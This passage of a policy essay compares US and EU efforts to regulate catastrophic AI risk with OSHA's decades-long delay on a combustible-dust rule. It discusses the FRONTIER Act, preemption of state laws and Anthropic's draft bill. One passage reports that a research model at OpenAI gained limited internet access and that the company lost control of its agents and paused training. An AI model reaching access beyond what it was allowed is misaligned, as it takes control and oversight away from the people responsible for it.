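- Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, with an independent audit every year.
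- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. That is close to the test the White House budget office applies to rules, and it also depends on the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance is one in a million or one in 10,000, so a verifier could reach almost any answer by choosing a probability.

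The bill sets deadlines like those in the 2008 dust bill. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing the verifiers. OSHA's record with the hazardous waste standard Congress ordered suggests the official would be late, but probably not by years.

The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December.

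On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a Senate AI safety bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

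The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced that month. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

These bills fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it. Congress passes only a few of every hundred bills, so a prediction that any given bill will stall is nearly always right. There is also no sign that the deadlines were the obstacle. Senators could not agree and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The dust bill also faced a hostile president.

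The election has reset priorities, perhaps towards regulation. Every bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats are projected to control both chambers, but President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. A month after the vote, the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Elections also affected the dust rule, which the 2008 vote helped start and the 2016 vote helped end.

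### Who gets to regulate

Federal politicians have put at least as much effort into stopping state AI laws as into writing a national one. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

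The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from adding their own duties on disclosure, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, and Trahan's office cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. States would keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection and privacy. According to Trahan's office, the narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. ARI objected to the override of state laws and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

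The dust case is a practical reason to worry about a federal override. When OSHA did nothing after the Imperial Sugar explosion, Georgia wrote its own rule within a month. Under an override, a state could not do that for catastrophic AI risk. If the Commerce Department missed its deadlines, developers would still have to publish safety plans, but the federal minimum requirements for those plans would not yet exist, and states could not set their own.

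This argument intensified when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal judge. Outside evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and a developer could pay its own evaluator.

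This would give Commerce a burden of proof much like the one that slowed OSHA, but higher. The Imperial Sugar explosion, which killed 14 people and injured 36 or 38, would barely have reached the casualty threshold even if every injury counted as serious, and nobody could have shown beforehand that it was imminent. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The bill did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim thought the bill better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates research.

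In June Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the October draft left out some of what the company wanted. He also said some ideas, such as its chief executive's proposals for slowing AI development, were too new to turn into legal text, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. In 2008 trade associations mostly opposed the dust rule outright, whereas Anthropic asked for a law and then drafted a weak one.

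### Action before anyone died

California, New York and the EU all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk before the incidents of 2026, without a prior disaster and without a court or legislature holding them to a deadline. The dust case suggests that governments will not act quickly on a hazard that has killed nobody, so this prediction is the clearest failure of the five.

The grain case explains part of this. OSHA could write a grain rule because the plants belonged to one industry and it knew roughly how many there were. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. The thresholds Anthropic proposed in June would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, praised the bill for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates". The White House had complained that the dust bill imposed such mandates.

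But grain handling got its safety rule only after 59 deaths in eight days, and AI had no equivalent disaster. A better explanation is that legislatures, not agencies, passed these AI laws. A legislature does not have to prove a significant risk, show that a rule is feasible for each industry or convince the White House budget office. It needs only a majority and, in the American states, usually a governor's signature. The legal tests that delayed OSHA would apply again if a law told an agency to fill in the details, as the FRONTIER Act would.

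A closer precedent for SB 53 is OSHA's first two years, when Congress let the agency turn existing private codes into law without public comment. In both cases, a government legally required what responsible companies were already doing.

Developers have also restrained themselves in ways no law required. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds.

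The company may have stopped because Congress was debating bills and investigators were taking an interest. Some grain elevators likewise installed safeguards after OSHA proposed its rule but before they had to. The timing fits this explanation, but the company had also just lost control of its agents, which gave it good reasons of its own to stop.

As in the dust case, the company that paused decided when the problem was fixed, and no regulator had to agree before work resumed. After a complaint about blowing dust in early 2025, Horizon Biofuels shut down, repaired a device and restarted, and the plant exploded that July. OpenAI seems to have changed much more than Horizon did.

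The 2026 incidents have been a middling test of whether disasters bring fast action, because they were visible but hurt nobody. They quickly led to bills, subpoenas and a lawsuit, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described politicians of both parties proposing policies in response. But more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no AI safety law and there was no binding federal rule. By comparison, the House passed its dust bill 83 days after the Imperial Sugar explosion.

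The record on deadlines is also mixed. The EU's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models began on the date set in the AI Act. But as the deadline for high-risk systems approached, lawmakers postponed it, much as Congress postponed the railroads' deadline for train control.

### How far one agency can be a guide

OSHA is a single agency in one country, and a hazard that went unregulated for twenty years is not a randomly chosen example of its work. Hardly any other regulator has to consult panels of small businesses or defend its findings in court under so strict a test, and both requirements delayed the dust rule. Predictions based on OSHA's procedure, such as how many years a rule will take, should therefore carry little weight for regulators in Brussels or London.

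Other causes apply to any government. Preventing something that has not happened is hard to value, and public attention fades. EU rules do not go through the White House budget office, yet the EU also postponed its most detailed AI rules under pressure over costs. This is only one more case, but it suggests that the delay has causes beyond American procedure.

The comparison with dust is also limited because AI may change while regulators work. The dust hazard stayed the same while OSHA worked, so a rule would have been nearly as useful in 2017 as in 2009. An AI rule could lose much of its value in that time, or the danger could grow so quickly that governments abandon their usual procedures, as OSHA did with its two emergency standards during the pandemic. The dust record doesn't show which is more likely. Dust also involved no rivalry between countries. President Trump has called existential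 risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 more countries, to create an international monitor for AI safety, according to Uuk. A regulator in another country cannot inspect an American developer's laboratory the way OSHA can inspect a mill.

### Faster rules, or later ones?

People who want binding rules soon argue mainly that the matter is urgent. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the government to certify new models, make companies liable for harm and create an agency for AI. Hashim argues that the summer's incidents changed the politics so much that Congress should now pass something stronger than a bill drafted before they happened. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also urged Congress to act quickly and accept an imperfect law. But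 OpenAI has objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

The dust case is this side's best historical argument. In 2009 OSHA had a disaster, a remedy and a sympathetic administration, but it chose to gather more information and never got another chance. If AI research is speeding up as much as METR estimates, a government that takes five years to write a rule will be regulating systems that are no longer in use.

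Some people who think early rules would be a mistake still take the danger seriously. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but thought SB 1047 targeted the wrong thing. Ball praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality", meaning roughly that it did not order developers to do things nobody knew how to do. Raposo thinks the EU has already made the mistake by asking too much of high-risk systems. Song reports an estimate that compliance costs about €29,300 a year for each such system, an amount that a large company would hardly notice but a start-up might. The objection is stronger for catastrophic AI risk than it was for dust, because dust hazards already had settled remedies.

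The grain rule supports this side, because it still reflected the engineering of the 1980s when Didion Milling's mill exploded in 2017. An early AI rule could similarly stay tied to the safety methods of 2026.

People who fear that the first rules will be late and people who fear that they will be wrong should therefore both care a great deal about who could change the rules after they pass. The FRONTIER Act would let an official set minimum requirements for safety plans and for verifiers, and presumably revise them. Anthropic's draft would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or say what makes a model safe, so only Congress could correct a mistake. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that overrides state laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.
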